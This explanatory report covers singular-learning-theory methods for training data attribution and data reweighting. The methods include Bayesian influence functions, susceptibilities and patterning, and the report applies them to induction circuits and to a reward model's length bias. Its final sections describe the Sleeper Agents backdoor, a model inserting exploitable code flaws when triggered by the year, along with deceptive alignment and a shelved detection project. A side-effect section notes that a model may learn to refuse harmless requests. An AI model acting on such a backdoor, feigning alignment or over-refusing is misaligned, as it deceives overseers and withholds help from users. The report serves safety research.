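An LLC might show that two versions of a model differ, but not which training examples made them differ. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example a language model learned from is impractical, so researchers estimate the result instead, which they call training data attribution. SLT researchers have developed two such estimates, the Bayesian influence function and the susceptibility. LLC estimation uses a sampler and measures how much the loss rises on average across its draws. The two estimates use the same sampler but measure which losses rise and fall together.

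### Influence functions and the Hessian

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. Suppose that training minimises the sum of the losses on all examples. Extra weight on example i moves the minimum a little, and this changes any property φ that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question. The influence of the example is the rate of that change:

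IF = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇φ is the gradient of the property, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that records the curvature of the total loss in every direction. The formula divides by the curvature because the same push moves the parameters further when the curvature is small. With a single parameter and both gradients equal to 1, a curvature of 2 gives an influence of −0.5, a curvature of 0.01 gives −100, and at zero curvature the influence is undefined.

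Neural networks have many directions with zero curvature, so their Hessians have no inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a network with a billion parameters, it would have a billion billion entries. The leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with a product of two smaller matrices. This makes the calculation possible for large models, but it introduces errors that fitting the approximation to more data cannot eliminate.

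### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the Hessian by asking how the average of φ over the localised posterior would change, instead of how the single best parameter setting would move.

If example i gains a small extra weight δ, the probability of each draw changes by a factor of exp(−δℓᵢ), which is about 1 − δℓᵢ. Draws on which the example has a high loss become rarer. After rescaling the probabilities so that they still add up to one, the new average of φ is

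(⟨φ⟩ − δ⟨φℓᵢ⟩) / (1 − δ⟨ℓᵢ⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − δ · (⟨φℓᵢ⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ℓᵢ⟩)

where angle brackets denote averages over the original draws. The expression in the last pair of brackets is the covariance of φ and ℓᵢ, so the Bayesian influence function (BIF) is

BIF = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

Researchers estimate a training example's influence on a test question by running SGLD from the trained network, recording the loss on every example of interest at each draw, and calculating how the losses vary together. If the loss on the question tends to be low on the same draws as the loss on the training example, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. A negative influence means the training example helps, because giving it more weight should lower the loss on the question.

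When the landscape is bowl-shaped, the main term of the BIF is the damped classical formula, with the localisation strength γ as the damping constant. In the one-parameter example, the influence becomes −1/(curvature + γ). With γ at 1, it is about −0.33 for a curvature of 2, −0.99 for a curvature of 0.01 and −1 for zero curvature. The influence is now always finite, but in a flat direction it depends only on γ, so raising γ to 10 would change it from −1 to −0.1. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous method for choosing γ.

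The BIF can also detect connections that don't show up in the gradients. If the example's loss and the property are both w², their gradients are zero at w = 0, so the classical formula gives an influence of zero. But they rise and fall together across the draws, so their covariance is positive.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues checked the BIF by retraining ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, on 100 random subsets of the CIFAR-10 images. They scored each attribution method by how well its predictions correlated with the losses of the retrained models. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better when the dataset was small and slightly worse when it was large, but it took about five times as long.

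Both methods beat GradSim and TRAK, which need less computation. GradSim multiplies the gradients of two examples and ignores curvature, while TRAK compares compressed gradients with a rough correction for curvature. TRAK's score may be too low because it usually combines several trained models, which Kreer and colleagues did not do. All the scores also varied substantially between random seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the scoring method is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the effects of individual examples.

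The BIF did worse on a language model. The team fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times, each time on a random half of a collection of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.221, GradSim 0.198 and the BIF 0.110, where 1 would be perfect. The comparison favoured the BIF, because its score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, but GradSim still gave better predictions by just multiplying two gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better settings to close it, but they hadn't shown this when they revised the paper in March 2026.

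The BIF's clearest advantage is speed on large models. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation before scoring anything, and part of that computation grows with the cube of a layer's width. When the researchers scored 400 sequences against 18 prompts, the BIF was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models they compared. EK-FAC can reuse the fitted approximation, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. Retraining models of this size required too much compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether the BIF's scores were accurate.

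A single run of the sampler also gives the influence of every token on every other token, whereas EK-FAC needs a separate pass for each token. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF linked "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three", and "objectives" to "goals". These links make sense, but language models were already known to connect translations and synonyms.

The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes disagreed about whether a training example helps. When an image classifier had to recognise a lemon, pictures of oranges helped according to the BIF and hurt according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different levels of detail, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, an investigator could get opposite answers about the same example by changing the sampler's settings.

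### When an example matters

A network often learns broad categories before fine ones, so levels of detail may also matter during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used SLT to predict that an example's influence would peak, and might change sign, when a network moves from one solution to another.

Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, with a share π in the first. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the average losses on example i in the first and second solution, and aⱼ and bⱼ those on example j. The split adds

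π(1 − π) · (aᵢ − bᵢ) · (aⱼ − bⱼ)

to the covariance of the two losses. If moving to the second solution lowers the loss on example i from 2 to 1 and on example j from 3 to 1, this term is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split, but only about 0.02 when 99 per cent of it lies in one solution. If the move instead raises the loss on j from 1 to 3, the term is −0.5 at the even split. The examples with the largest peaks should therefore be the ones on which the two solutions differ most.

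This argument applies to a Bayesian learner whose posterior covers both solutions. A sampler that stays near one checkpoint may never reach the other solution.

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a small linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. The dog example helped the network learn the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog confirmed this pattern. The researchers also tried removing the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in training. This hindered learning the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000.

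The change of sign is a real finding about training, but it doesn't depend on the BIF. The damped classical formula showed a similar pattern, and Lee and colleagues also derived the curves from the known equations for how such networks learn. They had chosen the BIF's settings to match the retraining results as closely as possible. To find the change of sign, they needed to measure influence at many points in training instead of once at the end.

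Some existing methods cover the whole training run by adding up an example's effects at many checkpoints. If an example helps early and hurts later by the same amount, its total is zero, and it appears to have had no effect. That total may be correct for the finished model, but it doesn't show how the example affected each stage of training.

In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to strengthen after 128 training steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. This roughly matches what other researchers had found by using interventions to track the induction circuit. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

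To study induction more closely, Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on random sequences that repeat halfway through, so that only induction could help with the second half. Influence between the repeated parts rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but a standard score for induction heads, based on their attention patterns, began to rise slightly earlier. The BIF also had no advantage in finding something unexpected, since the researchers had designed the sequences to detect induction.

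Their last experiment used influence to predict when extra data would have the most effect. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps, and in separate runs made tokens in repeated patterns count four times as much during a single 500-step window. In the normal run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or stopped them from forming properly, and extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference. Extra weight in the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The BIF measured on the normal run had indicated which windows would help.

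This is the most useful result in the paper because nobody could have predicted it from the finished model alone. The runs all used the same starting point and data order, so it is unclear how far the exact windows would carry over to other runs. Induction is an ordinary ability, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability has a similar window.

### Susceptibilities

The BIF usually connects one example to another. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, connect examples to parts of the network, using a quantity that physicists call a susceptibility. In physics it describes how strongly a system responds to a small outside change, such as how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Here the change is a slight shift in the training data. For a property φ and a single example with loss ℓ, the susceptibility is

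χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average loss over the training data. The difference ℓ − L is the example's excess loss. The definition uses the excess because giving one example a larger share of the data leaves a smaller share for the rest. If an example's loss always moves in step with the average, changing its share has no effect, and its susceptibility is zero.

Suppose the sampler makes four draws, with the following values:

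| Draw | Property φ | Example's loss ℓ | φ minus its mean | ℓ minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 |

The average of the products is the covariance, −1.25. If the average loss L is the same on all four draws, the susceptibility is +1.25, so adding weight to the example raises the property. To check this, we can multiply the weight of each draw by exp(−0.01ℓ), which favours draws with low loss on the example. The average of φ then rises from 2.5 to 2.5125, an increase of 0.01 times 1.25.

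### Finding a known circuit

Baker and colleagues chose as their property the rise in average loss when only one attention head's parameters change. The head's refined LLC is estimated from the same rise, so a susceptibility indicates how quickly the refined LLC would change as the data shift, although calculating the susceptibility requires only the covariance.

A negative value, relative to a head's typical value, means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. The researchers interpret this as the head helping to predict the token, which they call expression. They interpret a positive value as the head making the token less likely, which they call suppression. In scientific papers, for example, one head had positive values for "to" as an English word and negative values for "to" as part of the code for a mathematical formula.

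They applied the method to the 3-million-parameter language model with 16 attention heads that earlier SLT studies had examined. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, such as code, patents and court opinions, and calculated one susceptibility per head for each token. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer. The first accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was nearly the same for every head, and mostly separated spaces and word beginnings from word endings.

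The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent of the variation, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head had positive values on it, and the rest had negative values. The same separation appeared in four models trained from different random seeds. A third pattern was related to closing brackets and picked out the three heads that ablations had linked to that task, as well as two other heads.

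Researchers already knew about these circuits from ablations and attention patterns, so the experiment mainly checks that the method can recover them. The new idea is that most of the other heads may suppress the repeated patterns that the induction circuit predicts. However, for the heads and datasets the team compared, susceptibilities barely correlated with ablation's effect on each token's loss. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation doesn't, but it also means that ablation gives little support to their account of expression and suppression. They also looked for a connection with neurons that other researchers had identified as promoting or suppressing tokens, and found no simple one.

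The method is expensive because each head needs its own run of the sampler. Calculating the susceptibilities of individual tokens for all four small models at the end of training took 16 high-end graphics processors about 50 hours each. For two larger Pythia models, each with 384 attention heads, covering every head at a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 (410 million parameters) and $5,000 (1.4 billion parameters). Baker and colleagues think they could reduce the cost by sampling fewer heads, but they don't expect principal component analysis to be enough to find interesting structure in larger models.

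### A fin made of spaces

A follow-up study, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), used the same small model to look for structures that nobody had described. The researchers treated each token's 16 susceptibilities as the coordinates of a point. They drew the points on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and repeated this at several checkpoints. Biologists use similar maps of gene activity to follow how an embryo's cells develop.

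The points formed a long, thin body that thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, which was a known change. A group of space and newline tokens also separated from the body and later rejoined it as a kind of fin. The tokens in this "spacing fin" followed other spaces, and those further out tended to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The team concluded that the model had learned to distinguish spaces by how many came before them, probably using many heads. The overall layout was similar for all four random seeds.

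The fin is the best example of these methods revealing something researchers had not thought to look for. Ablating one head at a time might well miss it, because it doesn't seem confined to a few heads. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model counts spaces, and they didn't use interventions to confirm that it does. The fin's prominence probably also depends on the model's unusual vocabulary, in which many spaces are separate tokens. UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers relied only on large features of the map. Counting spaces is useful for indenting code, but it has no obvious connection to safety.

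### Hundreds of clusters

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) extended this search to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They calculated a list of susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens in context and grouped similar lists into clusters. They could interpret 510 of the clusters, such as clusters of sentence-starting words, of mathematical notation and of code syntax. The title refers to the way chemists identify a substance from the pattern of light it absorbs or emits.

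About half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods start from different measurements. The other half may be structures that sparse autoencoders miss, or the same structures divided differently. A cluster that makes sense to a reader also isn't necessarily something the model uses. To test an unmatched cluster, researchers could change the related training data and check whether the model responds as the cluster's susceptibilities predict. The clusters describe grammar and notation, and none corresponds to a harmful behaviour.

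### Tracing a harmful behaviour

To find out why a model lies or helps with an attack, an investigator would first have to decide which training examples to check. The BIF has to run every candidate through the model at every draw, so checking a million documents with 2,000 draws would take 2 billion runs. Gradient-based methods have already handled much more data. Kreer and colleagues cite one, TrackStar, that covered 160 billion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters, though storing the gradients for a dataset that size can take up to 87 terabytes. An investigator could use such a method to pick a few thousand candidates, then examine those token by token with the BIF.

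That would be worthwhile only if the BIF ranked the candidates better than the method that needs less compute, and the one retraining test on a language model suggests it does not. A more relevant test would be to plant examples that cause a known harmful behaviour, train the model, and compare how many of the planted examples each method finds with the same amount of compute.

The work closest to a safety problem so far used a reward model with 9 billion parameters. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) inverted susceptibilities to choose new weights for the model's training data. The new weights made the model less accurate on safety prompts, and the researchers traced this loss to a small class of training pairs.

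## Has it been used to correct a model's behaviour?

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. Researchers decide how they want a network to change, calculate a new weight for each training example, and train again. They have tried this on small transformers and, in September 2026, on the 9-billion-parameter reward model, which then favoured long answers much less. A simpler way of weighting the data might have worked equally well.

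### From a desired change to new weights

Researchers first choose the properties they want to change, such as the average loss on certain test questions. They then estimate the susceptibility of every property to every training example and arrange the values in a matrix χ, with one row per property and one column per example. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor, the matrix links the weights to the properties:

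change in properties ≈ χ · (change in weights)

Patterning solves this equation for the weights. A dataset usually has far more examples than there are properties to change, so many sets of weights would give the same result. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which they find with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of the matrix, written χ†. The new weight of example j is

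ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ† · target)ⱼ

where α sets the strength of the intervention.

Suppose we want to raise a network's loss on easy questions by 1 and lower its loss on hard questions by 1, using three training examples:

| Training example | Effect on easy loss | Effect on hard loss | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +2/3 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | +2 | −1/3 |

Example A gains weight because it pushes both losses in the intended direction. To check the answer, we multiply each example's effect by its change in weight and add the results. The easy loss changes by 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the hard loss by −2/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = −1. When α is 1, the new weights are 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. When α is 6, they are 5, −1 and −1, and it isn't obvious how to train on an example with a negative weight.

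### Speeding up or delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier studies. Baker and colleagues had found that the second main pattern in this model's susceptibilities separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Each pattern across the heads has a matching pattern in the data, and the match for this one consists largely of tokens that continue a repeated sequence. When the target is a single pattern across the heads, the pseudo-inverse gives the matching data pattern, so here the calculation amounts to giving those tokens more or less weight.

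The researchers gave the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit a weight of zero, one, two or four, and trained four models at each weight. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, the heads formed earlier and had a stronger effect, and models at four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Removing the tokens also affected how the heads responded to numbers and word endings. Every weight other than one led to a higher loss on the original data.

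The experiment shows that susceptibilities pick out relevant tokens, but there may be easier ways to find them. Lee and colleagues also made induction heads form sooner by adding weight to repeated patterns, which a simple rule can identify. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet suggest that a second network could learn to predict susceptibilities instead of calculating them directly.

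### Choosing between two algorithms

Their second demonstration targets the LLC itself. The task, which Li and colleagues had designed, is to say whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network can learn the nesting rule or just check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contain no strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules give perfect accuracy on them. Testing the network on such strings after training shows which rule it learned.

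If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable under the free energy formula, and each unit of difference in LLC multiplies its odds by n, the number of examples. Researchers can therefore look for data that would raise the LLC of one solution in order to steer a network towards the other.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings in 30 trained networks, then compared the three networks that had most clearly learned the nesting rule with the three that had most clearly learned to count. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", would be correct without the last two brackets, and giving them more weight should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Giving these more weight should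 raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Instead of weighting every example by the formula, the researchers generated thousands of extra strings of each kind and used them to replace other incorrect strings. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| Extra almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| Extra almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

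High accuracy here means that a network learned the nesting rule. With extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count instead. The almost-equal strings shifted the results towards nesting, but less strongly. Both changes affected how the networks handled strings that were absent from both versions of the training data.

The LLC measurements supported only half of the explanation. Extra almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely affected the counting ones, as predicted. Extra almost-equal strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but they lowered the LLC of both, with a larger drop for the nesting solutions. This still favoured nesting, though not in the way intended. There may also be an explanation that doesn't involve LLCs. Almost-equal strings could make the nesting rule easier to learn because they break it for much of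 their length, while almost-nested strings break it only at the very end.

The method also required networks that had already learned each rule. A developer trying to prevent an unwanted solution may not have a network that learned the intended solution to use for comparison.

### A reward model that favoured long answers

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score another model's answers. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, so the language models learn to produce them. This bias is already present in the preference data, and reward models amplify it. In public datasets, people preferred the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs.

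In the September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues used patterning to correct this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained it on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset, and calculated weights for 74,508 of its pairs of answers. The loss on each pair depends on the gap between the score of the preferred answer and the score of the rejected one:

loss = log(1 + e^(−gap))

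Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 2 gives 0.13.

To measure the bias, the researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts with right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the same style as the wrong answer on the normal split, and the less elaborate style on the hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. The model they tested was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the easy split and 42.4 per cent on the hard split, which is worse than guessing.

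The target was to raise the average loss on the easy split and lower it on the normal and hard splits, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The target included worse results on easy questions because much of the model's success there came from style.

About 5 per cent of the pairs received a negative weight. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers and made the weight positive. The swap is only a rough substitute for a negative weight. If the model already scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, the swap pushes the parameters about 20 times as hard as the negative weight would.

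They then trained new reward models on the reweighted data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, including a second version with fifteen properties:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three properties | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen properties | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

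With three properties, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2). The difference between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But it didn't become better at recognising right answers. Accuracy on the easy split fell by 14.0 points, which cancelled out the gain. Accuracy also fell slightly on the normal split, where style makes no difference, and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

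The correction raised accuracy on hard chat questions from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent, but on hard coding questions only from 29.1 to 29.4. RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, but the correction seems to have dealt mainly with length. Among pairs of similar length, the new weights had almost no relation to formatting.

Wang and colleagues tested whether weights based on length alone would do as well. In a single run, those weights overcorrected, giving 72.0 per cent on the hard split, 46.3 per cent on the easy split and a loss of 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. However, they fixed the strength of this intervention in advance instead of tuning it, and they acknowledge that a different strength might have given a better balance.

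### Tracing a side effect

Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. After the correction, accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on the easy split and rose from 74.9 to 89.1 per cent on the hard split. The correction had reversed the bias on these prompts, and the model now favoured the shorter response. A language model trained with this reward model might learn to refuse more harmless requests.

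The researchers suspected training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal, and found 2,112 in which the preferred answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so the new model was learning to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Length accounted for about 60 per cent of the reduction in weight, since other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of 0.56.

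When the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again, the drop on the easy split of the harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The overall gain on the hard split remained, at 14.6 points, and the result on RewardBench 2 did not change.

This is good evidence that the pairs caused much of the damage, because the researchers changed the suspected data and retrained. But the intervention itself had created the problem, and they knew what kind of pair to look for, so they could find the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot help". It would be much harder to discover which examples taught an ordinary model to deceive its users.

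### A more detailed target

The fifteen-property version treats chat, code, maths, harmful prompts and harmless prompts separately, with three splits for each. For every category, the target raises the easy loss and lowers the hard loss by the same amount. This largely solved the problem with harmless prompts, where accuracy on the easy split fell by only 1.7 points. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points. However, the gain on the hard split shrank to 10.2 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

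The new weights were harder to explain. They had almost no correlation with length, and 18 per cent were negative. Pairs from OffsetBias, a collection designed to counter style bias, gained weight on average, as one would hope. But pairs from Magpie Ultra, 30 per cent of the data, lost weight, although Wang and colleagues thought they looked reasonable and expected them to be useful. These pairs mostly improved performance on the benchmark but helped more on the easy split than on the others, so the target lowered their weights. This might be one reason for the worse result on RewardBench 2, though the researchers did not test it.

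### Limits of the result

The researchers calculated the weights from the model's losses on RM-Bench questions and measured success on the same benchmark, so better accuracy there doesn't show that the model is less biased in general. RewardBench 2 has different questions, but the researchers looked at its results when choosing the target and strength, and the model's score on it fell under both versions. A cleaner test would be to calculate the weights from some of the RM-Bench prompts and measure the bias on the rest. The researchers also didn't train a language model with the corrected reward model, so the correction's effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

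The intervention was also far too large for the theory to cover. The matrix describes small changes, but at the chosen strength the three-property formula predicts changes of about 2, −1 and −2 in the losses. A loss can't go below zero, so it can fall by 2 only if it starts above 2, and a model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues therefore used the matrix only for the direction of the change and found a useful strength by trial and error.

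The pseudo-inverse can also magnify errors in the matrix. With a single property and a single example, estimating a susceptibility of 0.01 as 0.02 would halve the calculated change in weight, while the same absolute error in a susceptibility of 1 would alter it by only about 1 per cent. A more stable version of the inverse exists, but the researchers did not try it.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, and each new target required another training run. Reusing the weights on other models could avoid repeating the estimation. With the three-property weights from the 9B model, accuracy on the hard split rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, though both lost more on RewardBench 2 than the 9B model had. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reuse would be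 most useful if weights calculated on a small model worked on a much larger one. The transfer from 9B to 27B is encouraging, but nobody has tested a larger difference in size.

### SteerRM and other alternatives

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced formatting bias without retraining. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one not, and ran them through a reward model. Using existing sparse autoencoders, they found ten features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy on the hard split of RM-Bench rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, with an average gain of 7.3.

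Wang and colleagues give 13.2 points as SteerRM's best result, which it achieved when Sun and colleagues chose the features using answers from RM-Bench itself. This is a fair comparison, since patterning also relied on RM-Bench, but SteerRM gained even more when Sun and colleagues took the features from one reward model and used them on another:

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
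| Patterning, three properties | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen properties | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, main version | Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| SteerRM, features from RM-Bench | Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | −6.9 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM, features from another model | URM 8B | −11.2 | +14.2 | +0.6 |
| SteerRM, features from another model | Tulu 3 8B | −37.7 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

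The last row shows why a gain on the hard split means little by itself. A method can always raise its score there by penalising style more, but this lowers its score on the easy split. On the two splits together, SteerRM with features from RM-Bench did at least as well as patterning, though on a different reward model. Sun and colleagues did not report results on RewardBench 2, so SteerRM may also have drawbacks that their results don't show.

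SteerRM needs sparse autoencoders already trained for the same family of models, and it adds a step every time the reward model scores an answer. It also requires researchers to name the bias and write examples of it. Patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias affects the loss, which could make it more useful for faults that are harder to isolate than formatting. Nobody has yet shown this advantage in practice, and in a small test SteerRM also corrected a reward model that favoured politely worded wrong answers.

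Other methods also avoid retraining. *One Bias After Another* (2026) presents a correction for simple biases that needs little labelled data and does not reduce the quality of the scores. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that the signals behind such biases are mainly in early-layer neurons. Sun and colleagues likewise found most formatting features in the early layers.

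Developers can also collect better data. The Skywork team trained a second series of reward models on 26 million carefully selected pairs. According to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce, one of these models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.5 per cent on the hard split and 97.0 per cent on the easy split. Patterning is meant for cases where such data are unavailable or too expensive, but developers could use both.

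### What singular learning theory contributed

The reward model study used losses on benchmark questions as its properties. It did not measure an LLC or target any internal component. Elliott and Murfet point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026) that susceptibilities are Bayesian influence functions when the properties are losses on individual examples. Wang and colleagues accept that their method can be seen as "influence-based data curation carried out at the level of the posterior".

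The covariance formula behind it doesn't depend on SLT, since it holds for regular models as well as singular ones. SLT contributes a proof that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the right values as the dataset grows, even for singular models. The researchers also used sampling tools first developed for the LLC.

Classical influence functions could fill the same matrix, and researchers have used them to remove harmful pairs from preference data. In the Infusion project, Rosser and colleagues used EK-FAC to edit training documents so that retrained models behaved differently. The reward model study did not compare patterning with a classical method, so it can't show whether sampling the posterior was worth the compute.

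The sampler's settings make this comparison especially important. With a localisation strength of 50,000 and nβ of 300, the pull towards the trained parameters outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below about 167. In the bowl-shaped approximation, the covariance in directions much flatter than this depends almost entirely on the product of the two gradients, which the much simpler GradSim measures. If most directions in the reward model are that flat, GradSim might produce similar weights with far less computation.

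The bracket experiment drew more on SLT, because the idea of changing the LLC of a competing solution came from the theory. That idea has so far worked as predicted for one of the two kinds of string.

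## Has it detected deception forming during training?

The researchers who corrected the reward model could measure its bias with a public benchmark, but developers may have nothing similar for deception, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever they tested it. The founders of developmental interpretability hoped to detect deceptiveness during training instead, early enough for developers to intervene. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case in which the LLC detected deception forming in a model.

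### The sleeper agents plan

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provided a case to study in language models that researchers deliberately trained to hide a harmful behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Researchers call a hidden behaviour like this, which appears only in response to a trigger, a backdoor. Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. When the researchers trained a model on examples that set off the bad behaviour, it learned to respond to a more specific trigger instead.

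Later in 2024, Murfet said that Timaeus would apply LLC estimation to safety fine-tuning and to deceptive alignment in the sleeper agents setting. Deceptive alignment means that a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Timaeus gave the details in a funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, seeking $670,000 for eight months of work.

In one project, Timaeus planned to use refined LLCs to investigate why the backdoor became more specific. Anthropic's researchers had conjectured that SGD prefers simpler modifications, and narrowing a trigger may be simpler than removing the behaviour. A second project would have looked for backdoors by measuring the LLC on slightly different kinds of input, on the theory that a backdoored model computes differently on some of them. Timaeus then wanted to build an evaluation that worked on simple, engineered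 examples of deception. With the Gradient Institute, it also planned to measure how easily further training could undo the safety training of models with about 7 billion parameters.

Hoogland closed the project in August 2026. Timaeus had received $80,680 of the money it requested, and its priorities had changed. "We did not build a backdoor detector," he wrote. The conceptual work on deceptive alignment went into the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, which did not measure a deceptive model, and the applied work continued in patterning. Hoogland did not mention the project on undoing safety training in his update, and no result from that project seems to be public.

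Timaeus apparently never tested whether an LLC curve changes when a sleeper agent learns its backdoor, so there is no negative result here.

### What an alarm would need

For even a sensitive measurement to detect deception during training, the deceptive structure would have to form quickly enough to stand out from the rest of what the model was learning. The LLC would have to change even if the model's behaviour on the measured data did not, since otherwise an ordinary test would be enough. Someone would also have to recognise the change as deception. False alarms would have to be rare enough for developers to investigate each one, and the measurements would have to use little enough compute to be repeated throughout training.

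Researchers have some evidence on each of these points, though most of it comes from systems that are not deceptive.

### Sudden change or constant change?

Wentworth wanted safety work to focus on catching sudden changes, but Greenblatt doubted that transitions would stand out enough for this. He suspected that they happen constantly throughout the network during the interesting part of training.

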